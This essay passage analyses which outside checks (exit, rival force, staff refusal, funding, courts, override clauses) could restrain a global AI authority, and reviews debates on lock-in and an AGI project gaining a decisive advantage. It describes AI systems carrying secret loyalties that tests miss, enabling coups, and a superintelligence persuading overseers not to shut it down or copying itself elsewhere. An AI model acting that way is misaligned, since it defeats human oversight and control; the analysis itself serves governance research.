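Pettit argues that a powerful party's good intentions are no protection, since intentions can change. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, quotes him as requiring "external checks", the last of which is the people's readiness to vote, protest, disobey and finally revolt. Simpson objects that a people strong enough to resist its government is also strong enough to dominate any individual. He imagines a slave with three kind masters. No master could harm the slave alone, but any two together could overpower him, so he still depends on their goodwill.

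The same problem arises among states. If any ten governments could jointly defeat an AI authority, they could probably also coerce an eleventh government. An external check therefore shifts power to whoever can exercise it. Dividing that power among ten governments is still useful because they have to agree before they can use it.

### Leaving

In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle announced that France would leave NATO's integrated military command. American troops left France by the following April, and NATO moved its headquarters from Paris to Brussels. Ten years earlier, Hungary's government had announced that it was leaving the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, and Soviet tanks attacked Budapest three days later. Withdrawal worked for France because its allies were unwilling to stop it by force. France also had its own nuclear weapons.

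Global membership does not remove the check that comes from members' ability to leave. Almost every state belongs to the United Nations, which has no means of stopping a member from leaving. The check disappears if the authority has enough force to keep every member in, as the Soviet Union kept Hungary in the Warsaw Pact in 1956.

An AI authority could coerce a country without military force. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) suggests that a few AI companies could one day launch the equivalent of a national strike against a country by denying it access to critical applications. An authority that supplied the software for a country's hospitals, banks and power grid could do the same.

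People can leave, just as states can. In September 1989 Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria, and tens of thousands left within weeks. Many who stayed behind joined growing demonstrations, and on 9 November the government opened the Berlin Wall, which it had built in 1961 to stop an earlier exodus. Emigration put pressure on the East German state only while a neighbour would let people through and another country would take them in.

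Emigration is the check that a world government would most directly remove. The law professor Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, argues that emigration gives people more control over how they live than elections do. One vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues. A family choosing a country decides which government it will live under, so it has good reason to learn about that government first.

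Somin concedes that a world government might make migration easier by opening borders between its regions, which could still compete over whatever policies it left to them. He doubts that this would last, because federal governments tend to take powers from their regions during crises. He also concedes that people with nowhere to go could still vote a bad government out, as long as the government stayed democratic. To illustrate how democracy could fail, he supposes that a world democracy has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, and puts the risk over a century at 37 per cent. The risk on that assumption is actually about 63 per cent, so he understates his case; 37 per cent is the chance that it would still be a democracy. He guesses that the real chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two of a world government's creation is far below 50 per cent.

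How much the loss of emigration matters depends on the authority's mandate. If it only inspects large data centres, most people have no reason to flee it, and they can still move between countries to escape bad schools or bad police. But a researcher who wanted to do forbidden work would have nowhere to go. AI doesn't remove the check in either case, although it could help a government watch its borders.

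### Armies and employees

A rival that cares little about a tyranny's victims can still stop the tyranny by force. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and drove the Khmer Rouge from the capital within two weeks. The regime had caused the deaths of more than a million people, and Cambodians had been unable to overthrow it themselves. Vietnam had its own reasons for invading and kept troops in the country for a decade.

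Under a treaty that covers the whole world, outside military force remains a check if states keep their armies. A world government with the only army would remove that check by definition. AI could remove it even without a formal world government, if one party's systems made everyone else's weapons useless.

A ruler also needs people to carry out orders. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, officials at the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut down the city. Although he had soldiers, he gave up after four days.

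A global authority with human staff would depend on them at least as much as a national government does. Its employees would come from many countries, and some would be more loyal to their home country than to the authority. So global reach doesn't remove this check and may even strengthen it.

AI directly threatens the check that comes from rulers needing other people's cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that small groups have always needed many others to help them take power, and that advanced AI could end this need. It focuses on three ways this could happen. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect, and those systems could pass it on when they help build their successors. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally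 good at designing weapons, hacking and planning.

Their paper is mainly about coups within countries, but an authority's director or host government could use the same routes to seize power. Such a coup would be easier in one respect, because the plotters would take over a body that already had worldwide powers.

Carvalho notes that governments have needed workers to produce wealth and young people to fill their armies, and that advanced economies built welfare states partly to head off socialist revolutions. If AI and robots did the work and the fighting, he argues, elites would have much less reason to bargain with anyone. He presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

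The check that workers provide by refusing to cooperate would probably weaken in stages. An authority could automate its legal department long before it had robots to repair a power station, and until then electricians could still go on strike. Davidson and his co-authors also want developers and governments to adopt rules against using AI for coups, audit AI systems for hidden loyalties, and share access to the most capable systems. An AI soldier trained to refuse illegal orders could refuse to cooperate with a coup, as Berlin's civil servants did in 1920. But the people who trained it could retrain it, so the check would depend on who controlled the training.

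### Money, suppliers and judges

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union and France refused to pay their share of the UN's military operation in the Congo. The International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that the costs were expenses of the organisation, but both countries still refused to pay. The UN ran short of money and withdrew its troops in June 1964. Under the Charter, members that fall two years behind can lose their vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly avoided formal votes for most of a session so it wouldn't have to enforce the rule. The United States gave up trying to enforce it in 1965.

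Global reach alone would not protect an authority from members who withhold money. The UN was a global body with soldiers in the field, and two members could still leave one of its operations short of money by refusing to pay. An authority could escape this check by collecting its own revenue, as the Danube commission did, or by running AI systems that earned more than it spent.

An AI authority would find it harder to replace suppliers than subscriptions. The most advanced AI chips are made with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML has sold commercially. A government that hosts such a supplier can withhold machines, parts and engineers. If the authority controlled the suppliers, it could withhold chips from everyone else.

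A court can sometimes restrain a global body that it has no power to overrule. In 2001 a Security Council committee listed the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and governments froze his assets. The UN had no court where he could contest the listing. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation that froze his assets, because he had been given no chance to answer the evidence. The Security Council created an ombudsperson in 2009 to review such cases, and the committee removed Kadi from the list in 2012.

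The court succeeded because the Council depended on European governments and banks to freeze the accounts. An authority that could freeze them itself would have had less reason to heed the court. Global reach removes this check only if no independent courts remain, or if nobody with practical power will follow their rulings.

AI could also weaken judges by reasoning in ways they cannot follow. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes a 2016 Wisconsin case about software that estimated whether offenders would commit more crimes. The state's Supreme Court let judges use the scores, but with warnings about the tool's limits. The developer kept its method secret, and the court could not compel disclosure. A judge could probably have understood the program, a simple statistical model, if the company had disclosed how it worked. Rost distinguishes this from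 a system whose reasoning humans could not follow even with full access. Better tools for examining AI might solve the problem of secrecy, but not the problem of reasoning that humans cannot follow.

Publicity has the same limitation, since exposing a document helps only if readers can tell what is wrong with it and somebody can act. In 2012 twelve national parliaments publicly objected to an EU proposal on the right to strike, enough to force a formal review for the first time. The European Commission withdrew the proposal but said it did so because member governments did not support it. The objections may have mattered less than the votes the Commission already expected to lose.

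### The first AGI project

Most of these checks could fail while others survived. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how one event might remove several of them together. If people can align AGI, somebody in the first project to build it must decide whom or what it will obey. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control both the AGI and whatever systems the AGI helped to build.

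An intelligence explosion follows, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that AGI soon leads to superintelligence. The project might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other means large enough for complete world domination. It could automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army very quickly, and disarm other military powers without bloodshed. It could also use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. At that point the project would be a de facto world government, created without a treaty. It could choose to share its models, but because the choice would be its own, everyone else would have, in Pettit's terms, a kindly master.

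The essay, an unfinished research note, presents an authority escaping every outside check as a possibility to take seriously. Whether it happens depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and whether the project can manage without outside suppliers.

Whether an authority can escape every outside check also depends on who runs the project. A private company is the least likely to do so, because its own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over. A government has no higher authority over it, but other countries could demand access to the model's weights and back that demand by threatening war or cutting off components for making chips.

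These threats have to come early, because an embargo takes effect gradually. Suppose a project's stock of chips would have doubled every year, and an embargo stops all growth from the first day. After six months, the project has about 71 per cent of the computing power it would otherwise have had. After five years, it has about 3 per cent, even if none of its old chips fail. A chip embargo could therefore greatly constrain a slow project but do little to stop one that reaches superintelligence in months.

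A threat of war works faster, but outsiders first have to know what the project is close to achieving and believe that waiting would be worse than fighting. Forethought warns that countries outside a project, fearing a world government, might steal its model weights, take shortcuts on safety or attack it. Trying to preserve this check could therefore cause a war or an accident.

A multilateral project would be harder for outsiders to stop. Its members would have more military power and might include every country in the chip supply chain, leaving fewer potential opponents outside. Forethought still thinks that the prospect of a world government makes a multilateral project more desirable, because members could oppose a partner that turned authoritarian. Adding members moves the checks inside the project, where they work only if each member keeps something the others cannot take away, such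 as a factory or an army.

The essay also recommends giving outside countries major benefits and credible reassurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. These reassurances are a check on the project's power if outsiders could enforce them, but not if they are credible only because the people running the project are decent.

### How far ahead the leader is

Forethought's scenario requires a large lead, and so far leads in AI have been short. Some developers release "open-weight" models, which anyone with enough computing power can run. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In 2026 open-weight models still trail the best closed models, and leading companies keep overtaking one another. This is evidence against any single project having a decisive advantage now.

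Today's competition between AI companies is weaker evidence about the future. Tests of released models leave out the models companies use only internally. A rival with an equally good model but a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many copies. And if the leading companies are all in one country, they may check one another without checking that country's government. Carvalho imagines AI companies becoming partly public and joining the security state, in which case one government could soon control several competing laboratories.

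How much a lag matters also depends on the speed of progress. Capability has no agreed unit, but suppose it could be measured and doubled every year. A leader six months ahead of its rival would then be about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubled every month, the same lead would make the leader 64 times as capable.

People disagree about the danger of a short lead partly because they disagree about whether AI research is accelerating itself. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but allows that bottlenecks might slow progress and let competitors catch up. For example, if AI does half of all research work a hundred times faster and the rest takes as long as before, research overall goes only about twice as fast. If AI speeds up 90 per cent of the work by the same factor, research goes about nine times as fast. The remaining tasks limit the overall pace, and some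 of them may require computing power or experiments that cannot be hurried.

Measures such as the share of code that AI writes don't settle this, because writing code may not be what slows researchers down. People's impressions are also unreliable. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI has improved greatly since then, so the result is a poor guide to how useful it is now. It is still a good reason to measure how quickly laboratories make discoveries, as well as asking their employees for estimates.

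Rivals only slightly behind the leader could remain an outside check even if AI progress is fast. A drone designed by a superintelligence still has to be built in a factory, and improvements in the leader's software do not immediately disable nuclear arsenals. Rivals may also need much less ability to protect their own weapons and networks than the leader needs to defeat them. If the leader needs two years to build the means of domination, rivals who are three months behind have time to respond.

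But if the leader can sabotage its rivals' data centres within a few weeks, a three-month lag is too long. The leader might also persuade rivals to stand down, or buy up the chips they need. Nobody knows which of these tasks would take weeks and which would take years, and estimates of the gap between today's models provide very little evidence about this.

Even a lasting balance among several AI powers would restore only some of the checks: rival force and perhaps emigration, but not rulers' need for their populations. Carvalho notes that his argument about elites breaking free of workers does not depend on whether competitors can cheaply catch up. Three governments might hold one another in check while their people had no way to refuse what their own government demanded.

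### Who can use the override

Designers of a global authority could also try to check its power by giving human institutions the right to suspend or dissolve it. Rost's proposed test for such a right is that identifiable human institutions must hold it and that using it "must not require capabilities that exceed those of the overriding body". He applies the test to a superintelligent AI system with a limited mandate, such as verifying compliance with a treaty. He excludes world government, but the test would be at least as hard for a broader authority to pass.

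Central banks are clearly subject to outside checks. Legislators may understand monetary policy much less well than central bankers, but with help from economists they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint someone else. These controls are partly independent, so legislators can replace a bank's leaders even if it keeps its reasoning obscure.

Rost argues that a superintelligent authority would make such controls fail together, because they all depend on overseers being able to judge what the system is doing. Six independent checks, each with an even chance of failing, would all fail together less than 2 per cent of the time. But if all six depended on one ability that humans had an even chance of losing, they would all fail half the time. Not all the checks described above depend on understanding the system, since a general can refuse to cooperate without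 following an AI's reasoning. But courts, publicity and decisions about when to withhold funds would all be less effective if nobody could tell what the authority was doing.

A superintelligent system might accept being overruled because its designers gave it that value, or because it concluded on its own that keeping human trust was wise. Rost treats the first as the unsolved alignment problem and leaves open whether the second is different. Neither meets Pettit's standard, since both depend on the will of the system that is supposed to be controlled. The alternative is a physical or technical barrier that the system cannot get around however clever it is, but nobody has demonstrated one that would hold a superintelligent system.

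Two possible clauses show how the test would work. The first lets a council of ministers suspend the authority if it finds that the authority's AI has broken its mandate. If only the AI can analyse the evidence, the council has a legal right that it cannot use. The second lets the council cut off electricity to the authority's data centres for any reason. This clause seems stronger because the ministers don't need to understand the AI to give the order, but it still fails if the AI can persuade them not to act, copy itself elsewhere, or replace the engineers who would carry out the order.

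The overriding body could have its own AI systems. Rost considers only a single superintelligent system, but he suggests that several with different objectives might check one another. Even if a council's system were some months behind the authority's, it might still catch a false inspection report, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. The council's system would have to run on hardware the authority did not control, and the council would need a way to tell whether the two systems were cooperating.

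## Where the two sides talk past each other, and which kind of irreversibility carries the risk

People who fear a permanent authority have sometimes argued directly with people who doubt that one is possible. Many of their replies to each other are sound, but some address a different kind of irreversibility from the one in dispute.

### MacAskill and Hanson on lasting values

MacAskill's argument in *What We Owe the Future*, which Hanson quotes at length in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, combines all three kinds of irreversibility. On survival, MacAskill argues that engineers can copy an AGI exactly, so it can outlive any machine it runs on. On policy fixity, he argues that people could give the AGI their own goals and it would go on pursuing them. On unchallengeable power, he argues that whoever controlled such systems might gain power on a scale no private body has had since the East India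 Company ruled large areas of India, and that nothing could dislodge their values once no competing values remained. He also uses this last point to explain why the values would last.

Hanson's example of competing bacteria shows that survival doesn't imply power, and his examples of firms and cities show that it doesn't imply fixed values. Both points are correct, but MacAskill's argument doesn't depend on survival alone. His later essay for Forethought relies on keepers who can restart the original AGI to check its successors. No firm has ever been able to bring back its founders in this way, so the drift of firms is weak evidence that such an arrangement would drift. Hanson does address MacAskill's argument when he doubts that an AGI could keep its values separate from everything else it learns.

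Hanson also accuses MacAskill of mixing up two ways in which values might stop changing. A single power might impose its values on everyone, or competition among many groups might spread the fittest values until most of the world held them. Competition could fix values with nobody in charge, and then people could not reverse the outcome by deposing a ruler or withdrawing from a treaty.

MacAskill has since described another lasting order that needs no takeover. If defending territory became much easier than conquering it, and stayed that way after people had invented every major technology, each power could keep what it held indefinitely. He thinks this might happen once people settle other star systems, since whoever claimed a system first could hold it against any attacker. Hanson's doubts about a world takeover don't apply to this scenario. Each ruler's power would be unchallengeable but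 limited to their own territory.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend markets and democracy as the way to govern the far future. They reply that early owners need not stay dominant. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. An owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent substitutes, and a democracy can break up a firm that has become too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil. This is a good answer if the danger is concentrated wealth, but a weaker one if the danger is concentrated force. The government could break up Standard Oil because Rockefeller had no army, but no government could do the same to a ruler whose star system nobody can invade.

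MacAskill and Hanson do contradict each other on whether a single power could gain control of the world without a sudden leap in one AI system's abilities. Hanson doubts it, while MacAskill thinks the change could be slower and involve many AI systems. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill expects that even if no small group seizes power, one country or alliance will become far stronger than all the others, because a small lead would grow quickly during an intelligence explosion. Evidence about how fast AI improves and how far behind the rivals are could settle this disagreement, but evidence about whether clubs keep their values could not.

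The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, has a different reason to doubt a takeover. MacAskill cites Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, whose argument depends on most of the leading powers founding the institution together. Schliesser thinks it utopian to expect something close to world peace among great powers already under stress from climate change. His objection applies to an authority founded by treaty but not to one founded by conquest, which MacAskill considers perhaps the most likely way for one set of values to become dominant. Schliesser observes that most of MacAskill's historical examples of long-lasting values came from conquest.

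### Barnett and his commenters

Matthew Barnett's essay on an indefinite pause and a commenter's reply to it are mostly compatible, though they seem to conflict. Barnett argued that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. The commenter replied that global totalitarianism was extremely unlikely and that a pause would raise the risk only slightly. The commenter found it hard to imagine Western countries accepting the surveillance in Bostrom's scenario, or being dominated by states that demanded it, and thought that even if an indefinite pause did require totalitarianism, people and states would almost certainly prefer to end the pause.

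Barnett and the commenter could both be right, because Barnett's claim is about what a long pause would require and the commenter's is about whether people would go through with it. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that governments begin a pause, and a 20 per cent chance that a pause, once begun, reaches the point where only a police state can keep it going. If people at that point chose the police state half the time, the overall risk of a police state would be 3 per cent. If they chose it one time in fifty, the risk would be about 0.1 per cent. The commenter is arguing for a figure closer to one in fifty, and Barnett's argument about what enforcement would require does not show how often people would make that choice.

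However, the reply depends on states still being able to choose. It works well when someone first proposes that everyone wear a camera, because governments will still have armies and the right to refuse, but less well if an authority has gained its powers one at a time, each for a seemingly sensible reason, and no longer needs anyone's consent.

It also doesn't address Barnett's other worry, that policies will become fixed. A legislature that keeps renewing a moratorium on AI may never have to choose between lifting it and resorting to tyranny, just as the United States has held back nuclear power without becoming a police state.

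Barnett's response to the commenter also only partly addressed the objection. He pointed out that about 26 per cent of the world's people live in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian states were enormously influential in the last century. But closed autocracy is a wider category than totalitarianism, and the commenter's doubt was about a global regime, which would have to cover the countries that now act as checks on such states. Barnett came closer to answering that doubt when he cited Bostrom's observation that people have organised themselves into ever larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. If that trend continued, a world government would become more likely, but its members might still be able to dissolve it.

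Another commenter did challenge Barnett's claim about what a long pause would require. If AI had hardly changed between 2030 and 2230, the commenter's first guess would be that strong norms, treaties and monitoring of AI hardware had held it back. Elsewhere in the discussion, Barnett doubted that a taboo would be enough. He said several rich companies were already trying to build AGI, which he thought had never been true of human cloning. He added that one defector might need to train a system only once before others could copy it, and that video games use the same kind of chips as AI. This is a real disagreement about how much power a long pause would take, and evidence about the cost of training and the ease of tracking chips could change minds on either side.

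Some of the confusion came from the word "pause". *Pause For Thought*, an account of the wider debate, reports that the participants couldn't agree on what the word meant, whether a pause was possible, or whether it would make things better. They also disagreed about matters unrelated to permanence, so two people could agree on how likely an authority was to become permanent and still disagree about whether to found it. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose counts permanent global tyranny as an existential risk, so even a modest increase in its probability matters a lot to her. Barnett's commenter suspected that Barnett was much less worried about AI killing or disempowering everyone, which would make any side effect of a pause look larger by comparison.

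### Why unchallengeable power may matter most

Suppose an authority is irreversible in all three senses, and the people under it can remove one of the three. If they abolish the institution, its ruler can immediately found a replacement. If they make its rules changeable, the ruler can leave them alone or make them worse. But if they make its power open to challenge, they can close the institution and rewrite the rules themselves.

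The main argument for treating unchallengeable power as the gravest of the three kinds of irreversibility is that outsiders can still ignore, resist or leave a body that merely lasts or a rule that is merely fixed.

Unchallengeable power is also dangerous because nobody knows in advance which mistakes will need correcting. Goldstein and Salib argue that choosing the right institutions may matter more than picturing the best future, since institutions can produce improvements that no planner foresaw. Marx identified real problems in early industrial economies, such as downward pressure on wages, and predicted a crisis. In Goldstein and Salib's account, property rights, free contract and democratic politics steered industrial countries away from the worst outcomes, partly by producing the welfare state, and nobody could have predicted the details. An authority that outsiders can't correct gives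 up such responses, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

Goldstein and Salib's historical examples are a favourable selection. The countries they have in mind were liberal when they industrialised, but some of them ruled colonies where most people could not vote to correct anything. Goldstein and Salib also warn that liberal institutions may need radical changes to survive advanced AI. For example, an election means little if somebody can copy AI voters by the million. Their argument supports keeping some means of correction, but today's means may not keep working.

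This argument doesn't show that unchallengeable power is likely. It is probably the hardest of the three kinds of irreversibility to achieve, so someone deciding where to spend effort might reasonably choose a milder but more likely danger.

### A model of checks

A simple model with invented rates shows how much external checks could matter. Suppose an authority begins jailing its critics, and five things might force it to stop: its staff refuse to cooperate, its funders stop paying, members leave, a court rules against it, or a rival threatens force. Each check succeeds at a rate of 2 per cent a year, independently of the others. With *n* checks, the chance that the abuse is still going on after *t* years is *e* raised to the power −0.02*nt*.

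| Checks remaining | Years until the abuse has an even chance of having ended | Chance that it lasts 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 9 | 2% |
| 3 | 12 | 5% |
| 2 | 17 | 14% |
| 1 | 35 | 37% |
| 0 | no limit | 100%, unless the authority changes its mind |

Going from five checks to four adds less than two years to the half-life of the abuse, while going from two to one adds more than seventeen. Once the last check is gone, the abuse can end only if whoever is in charge has a change of mind. If the chance of that were 0.5 per cent a year, the half-life would be about 139 years, and if an AI system that never changed its mind were in charge, the abuse would never end. An authority can therefore lose several checks without much visible effect and then become far more dangerous when it loses the last one or two.

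The model's biggest weakness is its assumption that the checks are independent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a single development disables all five, such as a project gaining a decisive strategic advantage, or AI reasoning becoming so obscure that no outsider can tell an abuse has begun. The chance that the abuse lasts fifty years then rises from 0.7 per cent to almost 11 per cent, and nearly all of that comes from the common failure. Adding a sixth or a tenth check of the same kind would hardly reduce the risk, so drafters would do better to look for a check that could survive whatever disabled the others.

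The rates are also unlikely to stay constant. A ruler who survives the first few years may jail the judges and buy off the staff, so that each check weakens with time. And the model doesn't measure how much damage the authority does before it stops. The Khmer Rouge held power for less than four years, so the model would count its fall as a quick correction.

Checks can also end good policies as well as abuses. If the authority were enforcing a limit on dangerous AI that everyone needed, and five checks could each end that limit at the same rates, the limit would also have a half-life of seven years. People who think advanced AI may kill everyone could conclude from the same table that the authority should have fewer checks.

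### Lasting values, lasting bans and states that cannot stop competing

MacAskill, who cares more about lasting values than lasting regimes, would probably say that the table measures the wrong thing. He describes a world in which every check survives but nobody wants to use it. After AGI, most new beings will probably be AI systems whose preferences are chosen by their makers, and parents may eventually choose their children's preferences too. A dictator wouldn't need to spy on citizens who had been designed to support the regime.

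The same thing could happen without a dictator. Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and MacAskill thinks moral progress may work similarly. If each generation designed the next to share its morals, that source of change would disappear, and the model would have five checks, each with a rate of zero.

The possibility that people will design children to agree with them is the best argument against ranking unchallengeable power as the most dangerous kind of irreversibility. The argument is weaker if one authority designs everybody's children, because that authority already has unchallengeable power, and outsiders could have objected while they still had minds of their own. But if millions of families independently choose children who agree with them, there is no single authority to stop, and only persuasion or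 rules about designing minds would help.

MacAskill also argues that power itself is dangerous, because people who fight their way to the top of a global dictatorship are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and because a dictator never has to hear an opposing argument. These concerns support the view that power is the larger danger over the next century, while his case for values is strongest over millions of years.

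*On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), a critical commentary on MacAskill's book, quotes his advice that if lock-in is coming either way, people should push for values that are open-minded and morally exploratory. Under an authority that answered to nobody, open-mindedness would leave people in the position of Pettit's slave with a kind master, able to explore only what the authority allowed. MacAskill could reply that if the open-mindedness were truly fixed, the authority could never withdraw it. But if the founders made a mistake in fixing it, nobody outside the authority could correct them.

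Barnett, by contrast, argues that a ban can do enormous harm without a tyrant. The authority behind it could be elected and easy to leave. He thinks AI could make people many times richer, help to cure diseases and perhaps stop ageing. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would have prevented even one death in ten, a ban that lasted twenty years longer than necessary would lead to about 120 million preventable deaths, before subtracting any deaths the AI might have caused.

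Such a ban would be hard to sustain if governments could easily leave, as Barnett's argument about defectors implies. A harmful ban would therefore last only if the authority could stop defectors or almost nobody wanted to defect. Few governments seem eager to defect from the restrictions on human cloning, and a ban on AI might last in the same way if people came to regard it as decent. The fixed policy alone would then cause the harm. In the permanent pause that Barnett considers unlikely, people would likewise come to see technological stasis as natural over several centuries, until some other disaster killed them.

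Others say that the world is already locked into competition between states. A country that stops competing for power risks conquest, so each keeps arming even though all would be safer if they all stopped. No powerful country will hand its weapons to an international body, so the arms races continue, now with AI. On this view, people who oppose a world government because it might be permanent are defending an arrangement that is also permanent.

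The argument describes a real trap, since each government may want to leave it and none can leave alone, but it proves less than it seems to. France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1940, then put their coal and steel industries under a common authority in the 1950s and have not prepared for war with each other since. They did so under American protection, which fits the view that rivals need a stronger power to guarantee their safety, but the United States was an ally, not a world government. States have also changed what they compete over and which weapons they allow themselves. Competition also preserves rivals who can stop any one state from imposing its mistakes on everyone. The present order may be very hard to leave, but it has more ways to correct an abuse than an order with no outsiders would have.

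Doing nothing may close off options as well. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett (not the Matthew Barnett of the pause debate) warns that governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI. He recommends acting soon, through policies that cost relatively little now and would let governments impose restraints later. If he is right, a government that refuses to build any authority for fear of permanence may permanently lose that ability.

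### How one kind leads to another

Unchallengeable power leads most easily to the other two kinds of irreversibility, survival and fixed rules, because a ruler who fears no one can fix the rules and keep the institution in existence. MacAskill compares the present to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, when rival philosophies flourished before the culture became rigid. Schliesser points out that this age is also known as the Warring States period, and he concludes that the absence of an empire helps different values coexist. He doesn't think diversity requires war, since it may also come from the division of labour or free speech. But he faults MacAskill for treating technology as what fixes values and paying little attention to the institutions that keep empires from forming.

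A fixed policy can also lead to unchallengeable power. Ord and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period after humanity has made itself safe from extinction in which people would avoid irreversible choices and work out what is truly valuable. Ord suggested centuries or more, and MacAskill has suggested as much as a million years. Hanson (2021) objects to the whole plan in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, and excerpts in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* give his reasons.

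Hanson argues that ordinary change is often irreversible in practice, because many small choices add up within decades to something that people could undo only with enormous difficulty. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger coordination than preventing a nuclear war, and he thinks it would deserve to be called world government. People would grow used to a static world, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending this period of restricted change required a strong consensus, a small group could block it indefinitely. With a 90 per cent threshold, for example, slightly more than a tenth of the voters would be enough.

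In Hanson's account, a policy meant to prevent irreversible mistakes calls for a powerful government, life under that government changes what people want, and a voting rule makes the result permanent. Nobody has to want permanence at the start. The forum post concedes that this is worrying but says it is better than AGI destroying humanity. It also argues that Hanson underestimates how comfortable people are with stasis, since societies before the Industrial Revolution changed very little by modern standards. That may be true, but it gives more reason for Hanson's fear, because people who are comfortable in a static world are less likely to vote to end it.

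Mere survival can also grow into power, as in MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose rulers have a 90 per cent chance of completing each period in office, and each period lasts twice as long as the one before, starting with ten years. They would have about a 48 per cent chance of completing seven periods, which add up to 1,270 years. If every period lasted only ten years, they would need to complete 127 of them to rule that long, and their chance would be less than one in 600,000. The argument depends on whether each period in power makes the next one longer, and nobody has good evidence about that for a world government.

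MacAskill suggests one way it might. During a rapid advance in AI, leaders will have respectable reasons to build surveillance systems, such as stopping people from making biological weapons. The same systems would help those leaders stay in office. A group might at first only want to remain in charge, then start making particular laws permanent once it felt secure.

### The lock-in paradox

Entrenchment can also protect people from unchecked power. In what MacAskill calls the "lock-in paradox," people may need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He wants to protect free speech, fairly free migration and political experiments, and he proposes a limit on national populations, modeled on antitrust laws.

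The population norm shows how such a limit can backfire. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critique of the plan, points out that the United States and its close allies may already be strong enough to dominate the world. A strict norm might therefore force America to stop immigration at once. People could then no longer move there to escape a bad government, so a rule meant to prevent domination would have weakened an existing check on it.

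The critique also corrects the comparison with monopolies. American and European law allows a firm to become a monopoly by making better products, but not by using unfair methods. A similar limit on countries would forbid conquest and enslavement but not restrict births or migration.

Goldstein and Salib's broader complaint about plans like the long reflection is that they sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice. They call such plans "faint-heartedly liberal" and would rather adapt markets and elections than invent new bodies to guard the future. Hanson warns about central powers that regulate competition for the same reason. A limit on power needs someone to enforce it, and if the enforcer is stronger than everyone else, the enforcer's own power still needs a limit.

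The paradox is less troubling when many parties enforce the limit. A clause saying that an authority may never command its own troops can work without a supreme guardian if each member keeps its own army and regards a breach as a reason to act. The clause helps members act together because they don't have to argue about whether the authority has gone too far. In the model of checks, this would raise the rate at which each check succeeds. With five checks, doubling that rate from 2 to 4 per cent would halve the life of an abuse to three and a half years. But the clause wouldn't help members that had already given up their armies.

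What the drafters entrench also matters. If they put a limit on AI training beyond amendment and it turned out to be a mistake, members would be stuck with it unless they could withdraw. Entrenching each member's right to leave would let members escape other mistakes, provided that nobody could stop them by force. But a government could also use that right to take the world's largest data centres out of the treaty and resume the work that the other members had feared.

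## What current proposals for governing advanced AI would make hard to undo

Proposals for AI treaties differ on whether a government could leave and keep its data centres. Under an inspectorate modeled on the IAEA, it could. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes the IAEA's inspections as the most cited model for international AI governance. At the other extreme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would require a departing government to hand over or disable its AI chips first.

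Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) also argues for a ban, but one that governments would enforce with tools they already have. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would gather most advanced computing power at a few sites under an international organisation, while giving member states the means to shut those sites down. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes "Intelsat for AGI", an organisation through which a group of democratic countries would build AGI together.

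For each plan, the table covers whether the body would survive, whether its rules could become fixed, and whether its power could become free of every outside check. Several plans are only sketches, so some answers depend on clauses that nobody has written yet.

| Proposal | Survival | Fixed rules | Unchallengeable power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate on the IAEA model | Likely for decades | Formal amendment is slow, but states can leave | No: states can refuse inspectors or withdraw |
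| MIRI's draft agreement | No end date | Yes, if either the United States or China blocks change | Not over those two, but close to it over weaker states |
| Treaty enforced by governments | May have no central body | Terms not specified | No, while governments keep their own forces |
| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | No end date specified | A minority might be able to prolong a pause | Only if members' off switches and weapons stopped working |
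| Intelsat for AGI | Interim terms due for replacement by 2045 at the latest | Two thirds of the votes can amend them | Yes, if the project gained a decisive lead before its members could stop it |

### Inspectors whom a state can refuse

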